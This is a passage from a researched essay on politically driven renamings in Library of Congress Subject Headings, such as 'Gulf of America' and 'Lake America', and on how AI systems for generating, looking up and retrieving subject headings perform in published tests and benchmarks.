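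Its best argument is that the order applied "Gulf of America" only to the US continental shelf, as far as the sea boundary with Mexico and Cuba, while the Library applied it to the whole gulf. As a result, "Campeche, Bay of (Mexico)", a heading for Mexican waters, now has "America, Gulf of" as its broader term. A program can quickly replace one phrase with another, but these two phrases cover different areas, so the replacement made the catalog less accurate even by the order's own definition.

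The committee also cited as a precedent that LCSH has kept "Biafra, Bight of" for a bay off West Africa instead of adopting the newer "Bonny, Bight of". It took this as proof that the Library does not recognize politically motivated renamings. The example is weak because it would show inconsistency only if the US Board had adopted "Bonny", which the committee did not claim.

The Library replied on February 19 that it "defers" to the Board, citing H 690. The reply did not address the boundary, the Indigenous guidelines or the deadline. Joyce told colleagues the same day that the changes would go ahead (*SAC response to LCSH Tentative List 2412a, Gulf of Mexico, Mount Denali*, 2025). They took effect on March 14, according to Code4Lib's *On Searching for Library Standards that Align with Library Values* (2026).

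Fox calls this "anticipatory obedience", the historian Timothy Snyder's term for doing what those in power are expected to want before they ask. She also says nobody outside knows whether members of Congress gave the Library quiet instructions or its leaders acted on their own. The label therefore goes beyond the evidence, since the Library's ordinary rule is enough to explain the names it chose, though not the comment period of less than a day.

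### Lake Ontario

The White House's *Honoring the American History of the Great Lakes and Renaming Lake Ontario* (2026), dated August 27, directed the Interior Department to change the lake's name to Lake America in its names database, according to CBS News' *Trump signs executive order to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America"* (2026). Two days later, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA updates Lake Ontario to Lake America in official Geographic Names Server* (2026) announced the same change in the federal database of foreign names.

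The authorized subject heading has changed too, and is now "America, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)". Sanford Berman, then 92, wrote to the Library on August 28, urging its staff "DON'T DO IT" and telling them they were not "Potus pawns nor MAGA minions". By Fox's account, the Library scheduled the proposal on September 3, published it on September 4 and approved it on September 11.

This time there was no comment period. The Library of Congress (2026) cited a 1947 law that set up a central authority for geographic names to stop federal departments from duplicating one another's work. But that law had been in force throughout the decades when the Library did invite comments, and the passage the Library quoted is not about comments. On its ordinary list for the same month, the Library took comments until September 21. It put a proposal to rename "African American History Month" as "Black History Month"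 on a list labeled May 2025 and took comments on it until March 2026.

The revision also affects headings for places in Canada. The Golden Horseshoe, the densely populated part of Ontario that includes Toronto, now has "America, Lake, Region (N.Y. and Ont.)" as its broader term. The Library of Congress proposed replacing "Lake Ontario" with "Lake America" in its classification too, even in the caption for the military campaigns of 1813, when the lake was not called that.

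On September 25, Canada's national library set up "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)" in its own list, Canadian Subject Headings, and told its staff to stop assigning the American heading, according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake”* (2026). The library said it did this because the lake lies largely within Canada and Canadians call it Lake Ontario. Other libraries can download the Canadian heading for free.

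### Following the official source

Political pressure delayed the replacement of "Illegal aliens" for more than five and a half years after the Library announced it. The gulf's heading took less than four weeks from notice to approval, and Lake Ontario's took eight days. All three changes spread far beyond the United States. A notice to New Zealand catalogers, *Changes to the Library of Congress subject heading 'Illegal aliens'*, explained the new headings to librarians who had no vote in Congress and whose country's immigration law did not use the old term. Everybody's Libraries, a blog by the maintainer of the Online Books Page, a large free catalog, points out that many American libraries adopted "Gulf of America" by default because they import records automatically. To keep the old name, a library has to notice the change, disagree with it and have the staff to reverse it.

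The Library can reasonably deny that it has been inconsistent. It has a written rule for place names and a designated body to consult, but it has neither for words that describe people. Someone could accept the Board's names for lakes and still think Congress should have left "Illegal aliens" to the catalogers.

But the Library chose this rule, and it has never applied it everywhere. H 690 makes an exception for New Zealand. For places in Britain, the Library of Congress sends catalogers first to a gazetteer from the Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. It requires the federal database for American places but allows more latitude for most foreign ones, and Lake Ontario is partly American and partly foreign. Matthew Haugen, a cataloger at Columbia whom Fox cites, notes that LCSH uses "Great Britain" where the Board uses "United Kingdom", and that H 690 tells catalogers to consult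 other authorities as well. He makes H 690 sound a little more flexible than it is, since the same sentence says that the Board's decision is preferred. The exceptions show more clearly that the Library can depart from the Board when it sees a reason to, and that it could have written one for waters shared with another country.

There are still good reasons to defer. LCSH contains names from every disputed border in the world, and catalogers cannot settle each dispute themselves. An outside source gives everyone the same answer, and anyone can check it. It also protects the staff. When a colleague asks for "Myanmar", a cataloger can point to the Board without taking a view on Burmese politics. If the Library followed the Board only when its staff liked the result, it would lose that protection, and its critics in Congress would have a fair complaint. The new names will also gain some literary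 warrant in time, as federal agencies publish reports that use them.

These advantages depend on how the source reaches its decisions. A library defers to a names board because the board is supposed to have looked at maps, local usage and the views of people who live nearby. Everybody's Libraries points out that the 2025 orders bypassed such review. The Library was then deferring to the president, whose decision the Board passed on. The blog proposes testing whether a heading helps readers find things, respects the people concerned, and matches what other libraries use. In its author's view, "Lake America" fails the first two tests, because hardly anyone uses the name and the president announced it to retaliate against Canada in a trade war. It passes the third only because the Library of Congress adopted it. The Online Books Page is keeping "Lake Ontario", and its software translates between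 the two names when readers follow links to other catalogs.

Rand McNally (2026), the mapmaker, also follows the Board, but it will print the previous name in parentheses where there is room. LCSH can't easily do the same, since it can keep an old name only as a cross-reference. The Library could instead wait for the Board's usual review before adopting a new name, and allow the usual three weeks for comments. The comment period would add little work, but waiting for a proper review would be harder. The Library's staff would have to decide when a president's order had bypassed one, and the rule exists largely to spare them such decisions.

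## When a model writes headings from memory

A library that imports its records gets the Library of Congress's revisions automatically, including any it doesn't want, but a language model that writes headings from memory can't pick up a revision until its developer trains it on newer text. Writing from memory is the simplest way to catalog with AI, and anyone with a free chatbot can try it. *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging* (Dobreski and Hastings, 2025) cites a survey of 26 universities, 13 of which reported using ChatGPT for cataloging, though many respondents doubted that such tools made them more productive.

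### How it works

A cataloger gives the model a book's title and author, often with a summary and table of contents, and asks for LCSH headings. The model writes them without checking the official list, predicting one word or part of a word at a time, as it does with any text. Its training text probably included many library records, since these are easy to find online. From them it has learned the usual form of a heading, with a topic first and then perhaps an aspect, a place or a period.

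The result can be a heading that sounds plausible but doesn't exist. In 2025 Holstrom, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging*, asked Microsoft's Copilot to suggest headings for Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about racism in search engines. One suggestion was "Racism in technology", which follows a familiar LCSH pattern but isn't in LCSH. Another response to the same request included "Bias in computer algorithms", which isn't there either. Chan, in *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, calls such headings "syntactically plausible but policy-invalid". In a catalog they would work no better than free tags.

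The model's headings also depend on the description of the book it gets. In *Leave the Judgment to Me*, a cataloger describes trying a browser extension on Tomas Cole's *Possessed Landscapes*, a book about land and conservation in southeast Myanmar. The extension uses the title, author, contents and abstract, and it first suggested the Salween Peace Park, which features prominently in the publisher's summary. The cataloger had already rejected that heading after looking at the text, because someone curious about the park itself would find little of use in the book. Two catalogers could disagree about that, but a model given only the summary adopts the publisher's view of what the book is about.

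### Why common and older headings have an advantage

A model that predicts from past text favors the headings that appear most often in that text, and most headings are rare. The Library of Congress used about 23,000 ebooks in its first experiment with AI cataloging. Half of the subject terms in their records appeared only once, and a very small number appeared many times, according to the Library's *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024). A model's training includes many examples of those few common terms and almost none of the rest, so a book on an unusual topic is likely to end up under a broad heading.

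ChatGPT's mistakes in Dobreski and Hastings's test fit this pattern. Its most common mistake was omitting a necessary subdivision, for example by writing "Butterflies" for a book on the naming of butterflies. Google's Gemini more often added subdivisions that were unnecessary for the title or don't exist in LCSH, so frequency can't explain every error.

Writing from memory favors old headings over their replacements. The Library of Congress used "Illegal aliens" or its earlier form for four decades, and the replacements are only five years old. The US Government Publishing Office's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings "Aliens" and "Illegal Aliens"* reports that every other heading containing "aliens" changed as well, so a model may have learned a whole set of withdrawn headings. An old copy of a record doesn't show that the Library later dropped its heading. Tang notes that the Library's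 bulk file of records stops at 2014. A model that learned LCSH from that file would know "Illegal aliens" well but would never have seen the 2021 replacements applied to a book.

No one knows how often models revive such headings. Developers don't always disclose their training data, and a recent model may also have been trained on the announcements and arguments about a change. General usage can also lead a model to use a newer term than the authorized LCSH heading. All six headings that the browser extension suggested for Cole's book used "Myanmar", although the authorized form is "Burma" and the extension is supposed to check its suggestions against the Library's online data.

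The Library's catalogers follow a rule for such names, and the extension overrode it without anyone deciding it should. Some readers would prefer the result, but it would separate Cole's book from the catalog's other books on the country.

A model writing from memory can't reflect changes made after its training. The heading "America, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)" dates from September 2026, so a model trained before then will keep writing "Lake Ontario" unless someone gives it the new heading. The same delay affects uncontroversial changes. The Library is phasing out subdivisions for an item's form, and a model trained on millions of older records will keep adding "Bibliography" and "Periodicals" for some time.

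### How the tests keep score

Most tests compare a model's headings with the ones human catalogers gave the same book. The Library of Congress gave *Algorithms of Oppression* the headings "Google", "Search engines--Sociological aspects" and "Discrimination". Suppose a model generates "Discrimination", "Search engines--Social aspects", "Digital divide" and "Racism in technology".

Precision is the share of the model's headings that match the record. Only "Discrimination" matches exactly, so precision is 1/4. Recall is the share of the record's headings that the model found, which is 1/3. A model can raise its precision by offering only headings that are almost certain to be right, or its recall by offering dozens, so testers often combine the two into a single score, F1:

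F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 under exact matching, which requires the whole heading to be the same. Concept matching compares only the part before the first dash, so it ignores the difference between the model's "Social aspects" and the cataloger's "Sociological aspects". "Search engines" then counts as a match, precision rises to 1/2 and recall to 2/3, and F1 doubles to 0.57.

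### The Library of Congress's experiments

The Library began testing AI on its own ebooks in 2022 and set a quality threshold of 95% F1. In the first phase, it compared the output of five open-source models with its catalogers' records. Annif, a subject-indexing program from the National Library of Finland, scored 35% on subjects. Large language models scored 26% at producing the LCSH terms that catalogers had assigned.

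The second phase, in 2023 and 2024, tested free generation more thoroughly. Staff had language models, mainly from the French company Mistral, read ebooks and write catalog records for them. They tried more than 30 combinations of instructions and formats. They also fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 1,570 example records, and tested both approaches on 400 others. The fine-tuned versions did best on every field, according to the Library of Congress' *Toward Piloting Computational Description*. Even so, *Exploring Computational Description* (Saccucci and Potter, 2024) reports 46% accuracy for subjects, compared with 80% or more for most fields.

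By August 2025, the Library was reporting up to 99% accuracy for titles and authors but less than 50% for subjects and genres, in *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (2025). Titles are easier because they are printed in the book and the model only has to find them. A book can be about the social life of New York without containing the heading "New York (N.Y.)--Social life and customs" anywhere.

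The 46% is not directly comparable with the earlier 26%. For the second phase, the Library defined accuracy as exact matches divided by the number of predictions. This measure resembles precision and, unlike F1, does not penalize a model for headings it left out.

Even 46% may be too high. Many of the ebooks came from a program in which the Library catalogs books before publication, and publishers commonly print the resulting record on the copyright page. A model that reads the whole file could copy the headings from there. It might also have seen the finished record in training. The Library listed both possibilities as open questions. On the other hand, a heading that differs from the record isn't always a mistake, since catalogers also differ from one another.

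Catalogers also reviewed the suggestions by hand, marking each one acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong. They left about 250 comments on the wrong ones, typically about subdivisions in the wrong order or places left out. The form had no separate category for a heading that was out of date, or for one that was authorized but unfair. In its summary of the first phase, also titled *Exploring Computational Description*, the Library named reinforcing "bias latent in training data" as a risk of automated description, but the Library's published scores do not measure that risk.

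The Library concluded that catalogers would have to review anything a model produced. Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026) reports that the Library has since tested reusing headings from similar books already in the catalog, which avoids invented headings.

### Tests of chatbots

In one of the first systematic experiments with a chatbot, Chow, Kao and Li (2024) gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 30 theses. Theses suited the test because ChatGPT was unlikely to have seen catalog records for them. According to Holstrom, ChatGPT formatted the records correctly 90% of the time but produced valid LCSH headings for only 23.3% of the theses.

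Dobreski and Hastings tested the free versions of three chatbots available in May 2024 on 50 LCSH exercises from a 2015 textbook for beginners. The exercises used titles chosen to make the topic obvious, and the researchers entered them one at a time. A typical prompt asked for a heading for *Chimpanzee: A Topical Bibliography*, for which the book's answer is "Chimpanzees--Bibliography". If a chatbot gave several headings, they graded the best one. ChatGPT got 54% right, Gemini 26% and Copilot 10%. They also checked whether each heading offered was valid, even if it didn't match the book's answer. ChatGPT's headings were valid 63% of the time, Copilot's 52% and Gemini's 48%.

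The scores are low for exercises this easy, especially since ChatGPT averaged six attempts per question. But the test used ChatGPT 3.5, a very old version, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The kinds of error are more useful. Gemini produced "Choctaw legends--[Thunderstorms]", and one of the fabricated subdivisions was "In Chinese", added to a heading for periodicals about Chinese deserts. Someone who knows LCSH would spot these immediately. A missing subdivision is harder to notice because the remaining heading is still valid.

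A year later, Holstrom tested whether chatbots were cataloging or copying. The test used ten well-known books, ten obscure ones, ten that did not exist and ten online articles. Holstrom asked ChatGPT and Copilot four questions about each item, covering two lists of headings and two classifications, for a total of 320 responses. None of the LCSH answers for the twenty real books completely matched the Library of Congress's record. Across all forty items, 40.8% of Copilot's LCSH headings and 25.9% of ChatGPT's were unauthorized.

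By Holstrom's counts, 49% of Copilot's headings for invented books, which had no existing records to copy, were unauthorized, compared with 29% for well-known books. For *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks*, six of its ten headings were identical to the Library's, including one as specific as "Cancer--Patients--Virginia--Biography". Holstrom concludes that the chatbots, and Copilot in particular, rely heavily on existing records instead of learning the rules. This is much more convincing for Copilot than for ChatGPT, whose share of unauthorized headings barely changed, from 25% for the well-known books to 26% for the invented ones.

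Copilot wasn't always working from memory. When Holstrom asked it for a class number for Noble's book, it cited a publisher's file that contained the answer. A chatbot that can search the web may therefore do well on famous books and badly on new ones, the books that most need cataloging.

More recent studies still find the problem. Han (2026), who repeated tests over time, reports persistent trouble with controlled headings. *Generative AI Meets Cataloging Practice* (2026) found that detailed instructions and examples improved the records, but every model tested, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, still had limitations in analyzing subject headings. Another study, Sun's *Evaluating AI-Generated Subject Terms for Cataloging Assistance*, was published in November 2026.

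### A shared test

These studies used different books and different definitions of a right answer, so their percentages can't be compared to measure progress. Tang built LCSHBench, released in June 2026, to fix this. It contains 22,346 books in 15 languages from the catalogs of Columbia, Harvard and Princeton. Only 23.2% of the books are in English, but the expected headings are always in English. A book qualifies only if at least two cataloging agencies independently gave it LCSH headings.

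The standard answer key combines every heading that any of the libraries used. This makes scoring lenient, since a model's heading counts as correct if any one library used it, though a longer key also makes full recall harder. Researchers who want a stricter test can use only the headings that all the libraries used.

Tang tested free generation with deepseek-chat, a general-purpose model, on 2,002 of the books. Its F1 was 0.161 with exact matching and 0.384 with concept matching. If precision and recall were equal, the first score would mean that about one in six of the model's headings exactly matched the key, and that it found about one in six of the key's headings. The difference between the two scores shows that the model often chose the right topic but the wrong subdivisions.

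Stronger models may do considerably better, so the scores are a starting point for comparison, not a measure of what AI can do. They may also overstate deepseek-chat's ability, because the books are real and their records are public, so the model could have seen the answers in training. Tang hides the answers to a separate set of 3,353 test books in coded form but admits that this is no guarantee.

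F1 scores also don't always match experts' judgments. Tang cites a 2025 competition on German subject headings in which the German National Library's system ranked fourth by F1 but first in expert ratings.

### A disputed heading counts as correct

None of these studies scores models on disputed or withdrawn headings, and no published test appears to do so. The studies mainly measure accuracy against existing records or a textbook's answers, so a model that repeats a disputed heading from the record is marked correct.

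This could happen with LCSHBench. Tang removed garbled entries and headings from other vocabularies but describes no step for removing headings that the Library has withdrawn. If one of the three catalogs still had "Illegal aliens" on a book, a model would gain credit for writing it, and if none of them had updated the record, a model would lose credit for writing the newer heading, "Noncitizens".

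Dobreski and Hastings's textbook dates from 2015, when "Slaves" was still authorized, so an exercise on that topic would have required a heading that the Library dropped in 2023. They also accepted terms that cataloging software would automatically convert to the authorized form. That is sensible for a test of usefulness, but a model could get full marks for using an old name kept as a cross-reference.

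The scores can also count a helpful suggestion as an error. The Library's record for *Algorithms of Oppression* mentions discrimination but not racism. "Racism in technology" is not a valid LCSH heading, so a test of LCSH should mark it wrong, but it describes Noble's argument better than anything in the official record. A cataloger who saw it could look for an authorized heading about racism or propose a new one. Holstrom makes a similar point about the chatbots' suggestions for a history of cycling in Seattle. Their headings on public health and climate change were unauthorized but might prompt a cataloger to consider those topics.

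Holstrom's study also comes closest to checking for offensive terms. Holstrom identified no problematic headings from either chatbot, even on race, identity and gender, and suggests that their developers designed them to be inoffensive. This is some evidence that models will not routinely bring back the worst old headings. But only one person reviewed the roughly 700 LCSH headings for forty items, and Holstrom did not choose the items to elicit withdrawn terms. Checking headings for offensive words also cannot reveal subjects that the model left out.

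## When a model is tied to an official list or to earlier records

The obvious way to prevent invented headings is to stop the model from relying on memory. Some developers let the model write headings and then look them up in LCSH. Others search LCSH for the headings closest in meaning to a description of the book, or take headings from catalogers' existing records. All of these methods reduce invention, but they also tie the model to other people's choices, and those choices differ by method.

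### Looking headings up

*Better Recommendations* (Tang and Jiang, 2025) describes the basic procedure. A cataloger enters a book's title, author, abstract and table of contents, or uploads photographs of its pages. A language model suggests headings, and a program sends each one to the Library of Congress's linked data service, an online copy of LCSH that software can search. The service returns the closest official forms and related terms. The model then revises its suggestions, and the cataloger sees a final list with links to the official entries.

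Tang and Jiang built this as a chatbot, as a browser extension, and as a server that other models can call. They report enthusiastic feedback from librarians but give no accuracy figures. The model writes the final list after the lookup, and Tang and Jiang describe no second check, so the model can leave out a correction or introduce a new mistake.

Chan gives Claude, Anthropic's model, more information and more freedom. Claude can search the official list without limit, read scope notes, and check whether a heading can be subdivided by place. Even so, Chan's preliminary tests showed that looking headings up was not enough. When Chan asked Claude to justify how it had assembled some headings, its response attributed them to its training and did not cite the Library's manual. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because the rules for combining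 headings are in the manual, not the list. Chan is now converting the manual's 300-odd instruction sheets into a form Claude can search, and has designed a comparison of six setups, which has no results yet.

A third system, by Eric Chow, splits the job into four steps, which Tang lists as conceptual analysis, quantitative filtering, authority validation and writing the catalog fields. A machine-written summary on the news site PulseAugur reports promising agreement with professional indexers in early tests. It also reports differences over how specific to be and how to apply the recent policy on form subdivisions, so access to the official list doesn't guarantee that a model follows the latest rules for using it.

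Miller (2026), in *Validating Library of Congress Subject Headings*, presents a program that only checks headings. It takes a finished heading and returns a verdict of valid, invalid or questionable, with a confidence score. Miller extracted 3,628 rules from the manual. Ordinary code applies the mechanical ones, such as whether a heading can be subdivided by place. Claude Haiku 5.5 answers narrow questions that no list could settle, such as whether "Art, Early Renaissance" counts as an art form qualified by period. The program also uses 519 summaries of the Library's editorial meetings, because decisions made there sometimes override the manual. For example, the manual's wording would rule out "Computer crimes--Law and legislation", but a 2014 meeting allowed it.

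To test for false alarms, Miller ran 1,000 authorized headings through the program with their authorized status hidden. The program marked five as invalid. Miller also considers four of those invalid, because they break the Library's own rules, so the program made one clear mistake. That is an impressive result, though the test doesn't measure how many bad headings the program would accept. A check costs about a fifth of a cent when it needs the language model.

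Even a perfect checker could only compare headings with the Library's approved list. It would have accepted "Illegal aliens" until November 12, 2021, and started rejecting "Lake Ontario" in September 2026. This gives it an advantage over a model writing from memory, which would miss both changes. But a library using such a tool also adopts each official decision as soon as the online list changes, including decisions it might have wanted to resist.

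### The Salween Peace Park

The cataloging of *Possessed Landscapes*, Tomas Cole's book on southeast Myanmar, shows how much can go wrong when every heading has supposedly been checked. Laura Daniels, who directs cataloging at Cornell University Library, cataloged the book in May 2025 and describes the work in *Leave the Judgment to Me*. The first topic Daniels wrote down was the Salween Peace Park, which Indigenous Karen communities manage. The others were Indigenous sovereignty, land conservation, and Indigenous cosmologies and ways of knowing.

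LCSH had no suitable heading for most of these. It redirects "Indigenous knowledge systems" to "Ethnoscience", a term Daniels found marginalizing because it treats non-Indigenous knowledge as the unspoken norm and lumps all Indigenous peoples together. "Sovereignty" is listed under "International law" and "Political science", which suggested the wrong kind of book. A related heading, "Self-determination, National", concerns nationalism, but Cole describes a way of managing land that is opposed to nationalism. Daniels also rejected the park as a subject, because the book isn't really about it.

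Daniels finally chose nine headings. One was "Indigenous peoples--Land tenure--Burma". The other eight covered the social and political aspects of protected areas, land use, ethnoscience and the conservation of natural resources, all with "Burma" as the place.

Daniels then tried a browser extension, apparently Tang and Jiang's. Besides a heading for the park, it suggested others for Indigenous land tenure, nature conservation, national self-determination, political ecology, and the country's politics.

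The land tenure heading nearly matches one of Daniels's own. "Political ecology" seems reasonable for a book about conservation and power, and it is neater than eight headings for social and political aspects. But the tool left out Indigenous knowledge and suggested national self-determination, which Daniels had considered and ruled out. The publisher's summary mentions a "demand for self-determination", so the tool probably matched those words to a heading with a narrower meaning. The heading exists, so looking it up wouldn't reveal the mistake.

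The experiment tested one tool on one book, and Daniels calls it preliminary. *Review of LCSH Recommendation Tool* (Ferguson, 2026) identifies the extension's model as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well out of date. A newer model with the full text might do much better, but it would still have to choose between "Myanmar" and "Burma".

Daniels didn't know why the tool used "Myanmar" when the authorized form is "Burma". The lookup may have checked only the main topics, or the model may have put "Myanmar" back when it wrote the final list. Either would be an ordinary software fault, but fixing it would not make the result neutral. A military government changed the country's English name to Myanmar in 1989, and the US government has continued to use "Burma". Using "Burma", as LCSH requires, follows the American position and keeps books on the country together, while "Myanmar" is the name in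 Cole's own title and probably the one more readers will type.

Someone can be held responsible for "Burma", because a reader who objects can find the rule behind it and ask the Library to change it. The tool's "Myanmar" has no such rule behind it. A library may have good reasons to prefer "Myanmar", but it should then use that name for all its books on the country, not just those that went through the extension.

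"Ethnoscience" raises the same problem less visibly. If the model had proposed "Indigenous knowledge systems", a lookup that worked properly would have replaced it with "Ethnoscience". Daniels used that heading too, but only after considering what was wrong with it. A cataloger who saw only the corrected list might never learn that the heading had problems to consider.

### Finding the nearest headings

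In the second method, a program turns every heading in LCSH into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the description of a book. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can retrieve the headings closest in meaning to the description. Other models can then rerank these candidates and choose a few. Since every candidate comes from LCSH, the program can't return a heading that isn't in it.

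In LCSHBench, the shared test of subject headings, Tang measured how well the first stage works when the program searches about 515,000 headings. The scores below show recall within the first 10, 50 or 200 candidates, counting only exact matches.

| Method | First 10 | First 50 | First 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small on-device model, retrained by Tang | 0.334 | 0.512 | 0.659 |
| OpenAI's larger embedding model | 0.297 | 0.480 | 0.623 |
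| OpenAI's smaller embedding model | 0.232 | 0.377 | 0.511 |
| Small on-device model, as supplied | 0.166 | 0.283 | 0.407 |
| Most common headings, same list for every book | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.130 |

The last row is a baseline that ignores the book and always offers the 200 most common headings. It still finds 13% of the correct headings on average, with 21.8% for Japanese books and 8.7% for English ones. A program can therefore look moderately competent on a Japanese collection just by favoring popular headings.

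A book's language also affects how well the real systems perform, because LCSH is in English and the program has to match a Korean or Arabic description to an English phrase. Before retraining, the small model found 47.7% of the correct headings for English books but only 26.0% for Russian ones. Tang retrained it on other books' records and headings, which took about fifteen minutes and cost less than a dollar. The retrained model found 66.8% for Korean and 68.9% for Arabic, well ahead of OpenAI's larger model. OpenAI's model stayed slightly ahead for English and Russian, and overall when only the main topic had to match. A library that chose a system by its average score could therefore end up with the worse one for its own readers. These results come from Tang's development set, so the retrained model's lead still needs confirming on the books Tang held back.

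The table also leaves out headings that the method can't find. Catalogers follow the manual to build many headings from parts, and the finished combinations are not on the list. The list contained only 41% of the exact headings in the answer key, compared with 85% of the main topics. Tang excluded 519 of the 2,002 books from the exact scores because none of their headings were on the list.

When Tang had the language model deepseek-chat choose final headings from a retrieved pool, its F1 was 0.118 for exact headings and 0.318 for main topics, lower than the 0.161 and 0.384 it scored when it wrote freely. This may be because a model that writes freely can assemble a correct heading that the list doesn't contain in full. Restricting it to the list prevented it from inventing headings but also from using legitimate combinations.

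One way around this is to use a simpler list such as FAST, a vocabulary derived from LCSH that avoids most of these long combinations. The Digital Orientalist's *Exploring the Future of Library Cataloging with AI and Multilingual Embeddings* (2025) describes a retrieval experiment that Chow built around FAST. San Diego State University's *FAST/Homosaurus Subject Assigner* adds a second list, the Homosaurus, which specializes in LGBTQ+ topics, so the program can offer terms that are missing from a general vocabulary or worded differently there. Whoever sets up the tool has to choose the lists before any book goes in, and that choice determines which terms the model can use to describe the people in the book.

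### Free keywords first, official terms second

The German National Library built a system that combined free text generation with retrieval. Kluge and Kähler (2025) describe it in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*. They entered it in a competition to label publications from Germany's national technical library with terms from the GND, the official vocabulary that German libraries use.

The system first asks several language models for keywords, giving them a title and abstract and a few worked examples but no official list. It uses twenty combinations of models and examples. An embedding model then maps each keyword to the nearest GND term. The system gives every term two scores between 0 and 1. The ensemble score adds up how closely the keywords matched the term and divides the total by twenty, so a term does well if many combinations lead to it. The relevance score comes from another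 language model, which rates how well the term suits the text. The final score is a weighted average:

final score = 0.3 × ensemble score + 0.7 × relevance score

Suppose ten of the twenty combinations lead to a term, each with a similarity of 0.9. The term's ensemble score is then 0.45. If the other model rates the term's relevance at 0.8, the final score is 0.695. The weights favor relevance because this ordered the terms best in the library's own trials.

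The system came fourth on average recall when the organizers compared its terms with those in existing records, but first when subject specialists rated its suggestions. (Tang describes the fourth place as a ranking by F1, but on F1 for the first five suggestions, the system was third among the five leading teams.) Annif, the Finnish program that the Library of Congress also tried, had the best average recall against existing records but only the fourth best once the specialists had set aside terms that were correct but irrelevant.

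Kluge and Kähler suggest that one reason for this result is that they hadn't trained their system on the technical library's records, so it could suggest helpful terms that didn't follow the library's formal rules. The result is good evidence that resembling past records is different from satisfying an expert. It is weaker evidence about disputed terms, because the specialists were judging relevance, not fairness.

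The system was best at specific terms that the abstract mentioned or paraphrased. It often missed general ones, suggesting "international law" and "European law" where the record had "law". The specialists scored it lowest on history and highest on computer science.

The most instructive failure of Kluge and Kähler's system came from a gap in the list. The version of the GND supplied for the competition left out most names, including those of countries. When a model correctly suggested a country, the mapping step attached the keyword to the nearest term in the list, even though that term was unrelated. Rejecting weak matches didn't solve the problem. Kluge and Kähler added 109,382 names from their own library's catalog so that keywords could match those instead of unrelated terms, and then deleted the names from the results.

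### Learning or copying from earlier records

The third method relies on catalogers' earlier work. One of Annif's algorithms matches words in a text to terms on the official list. Another, called Omikuji, learns from thousands of cataloged items which words tend to go with which headings. For a new text, it returns a ranked list of headings with a score for each. Several national libraries use Annif in their daily work.

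A program that learns this way can pick up connections that the text never states. Kluge and Kähler describe a chapter on farming and economic growth that catalogers had labeled "Economic theory". Their own system missed that term, and they think a program trained on records might have an advantage with such cases. But such a program needs examples, and the Library of Congress' *UN ECD presentation* notes that there are very few for each subject. A new heading has none, so the program can't learn to suggest "Noncitizens" until catalogers have used it on enough books and someone has retrained the program on the records for those books.

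OCLC's suggestions for catalogers also draw on the hundreds of millions of past records in WorldCat, according to Information Today Europe's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter*. Libraries can choose which kinds of suggestion to see.

The Library of Congress has tested a program in its own cataloging software that suggests headings taken from similar records. Newsroom America reports that the Library's staff made an embedding for each of about 20.3 million catalog records. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers and represents the record's headings, class number, summary, table of contents and notes. When a cataloger has a book without headings, the program finds the most similar records and offers their headings to reuse or adapt.

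The Library says that because the program uses only real records, "there is no risk in generating false or hallucinated subject headings". That is nearly right about hallucinated headings, because the program can't produce "Racism in technology" unless a cataloger once did. But catalogers make mistakes, and Miller's test found four headings in a thousand that the Library had authorized against its own rules.

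A genuine heading can still be false of a particular book. For the study of career criminals in the training course, the most similar record was under "Recidivists", which was a cataloger's workaround. A program that copied that record would have repeated the workaround, and if it did the same for ten more books, the heading would look like a firm consensus to the next cataloger.

Copying earlier records also doesn't fix disputed headings. "Illegal aliens" was a heading on thousands of records, and each one would have made the program more likely to suggest it. But once a library has corrected its records, a program that reads the current versions will pass on the corrections. The value of copying therefore depends on how well libraries maintain their records.

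The Library also used the embeddings for searching. A language model turns a reader's question into what the Library calls a phantom record, with an invented title, summary and headings, and the program looks for the real records nearest to it. *AI Sandbox Series* (Downes, 2026) mentions a visual map of the catalog with a "Communities" view, which groups records by the embedding model's organization instead of the Library's classification. This gives readers another way to browse, but no scope notes or written rules explain why two books are grouped together.

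### A book on white flight

Kevin Kruse's *White Flight* is a hard case for all of these systems because LCSH has no heading for its subject. The Library of Congress refused to create one in 2024, citing its rule on neutral wording. Any competent model would probably suggest "White flight" for the book anyway, since that is its title.

A system that looks headings up would find no authorized entry for "White flight" and prompt the model to revise. The model might then choose "Migration, Internal" and "Race relations", with Atlanta as the place. Both headings are valid and true of the book. But the final list would look complete, and the cataloger couldn't tell from it that the main subject was missing. Tang and Jiang's extension does somewhat better because it also displays the model's first suggestions and the lookup results, where a careful cataloger could notice that "White flight" had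 failed.

A system that retrieves the nearest headings would never propose the term. It would return the closest headings, perhaps something about suburbs or segregation, and their similarity scores might be high enough to make the match seem good. Kluge and Kähler's trouble with country names suggests that a cutoff for weak matches would not reliably show that a heading is missing.

The Library's record search might be the best at finding related books, because summaries and tables of contents can contain the phrase "white flight" even though the headings don't. It would then offer the headings that earlier catalogers had used because they had no better one. Each new book on the subject would get the same substitutes, which would come to look like normal practice.

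The phantom record could be more helpful to a reader. A question about white flight would probably produce a phantom record with "White flight" among its headings. That heading is invented, but it does no harm here because the program uses it only to find real books.

Catalogers could get similar help if the software recorded and reported failed lookups. Kluge and Kähler's solution for country names would also work for missing topics. A library could keep a supplementary list of concepts that LCSH lacks, match the model's suggestions against it, and show the cataloger any match as a missing heading. The cataloger could then add the phrase as a free tag, which Chow, Kao and Li recommended for useful terms that aren't authorized. A running count of these failures would also show the Library of Congress how many books need a new heading, which is the kind of evidence required under literary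 warrant.

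## What changes when one system labels everything

A list of missing concepts helps only if somebody notices they are missing, and catalogers often notice different things in the same book. When many people catalog a collection, some of those differences remain in the records, whereas a single system applies the same habits to every book.

### How much catalogers differ

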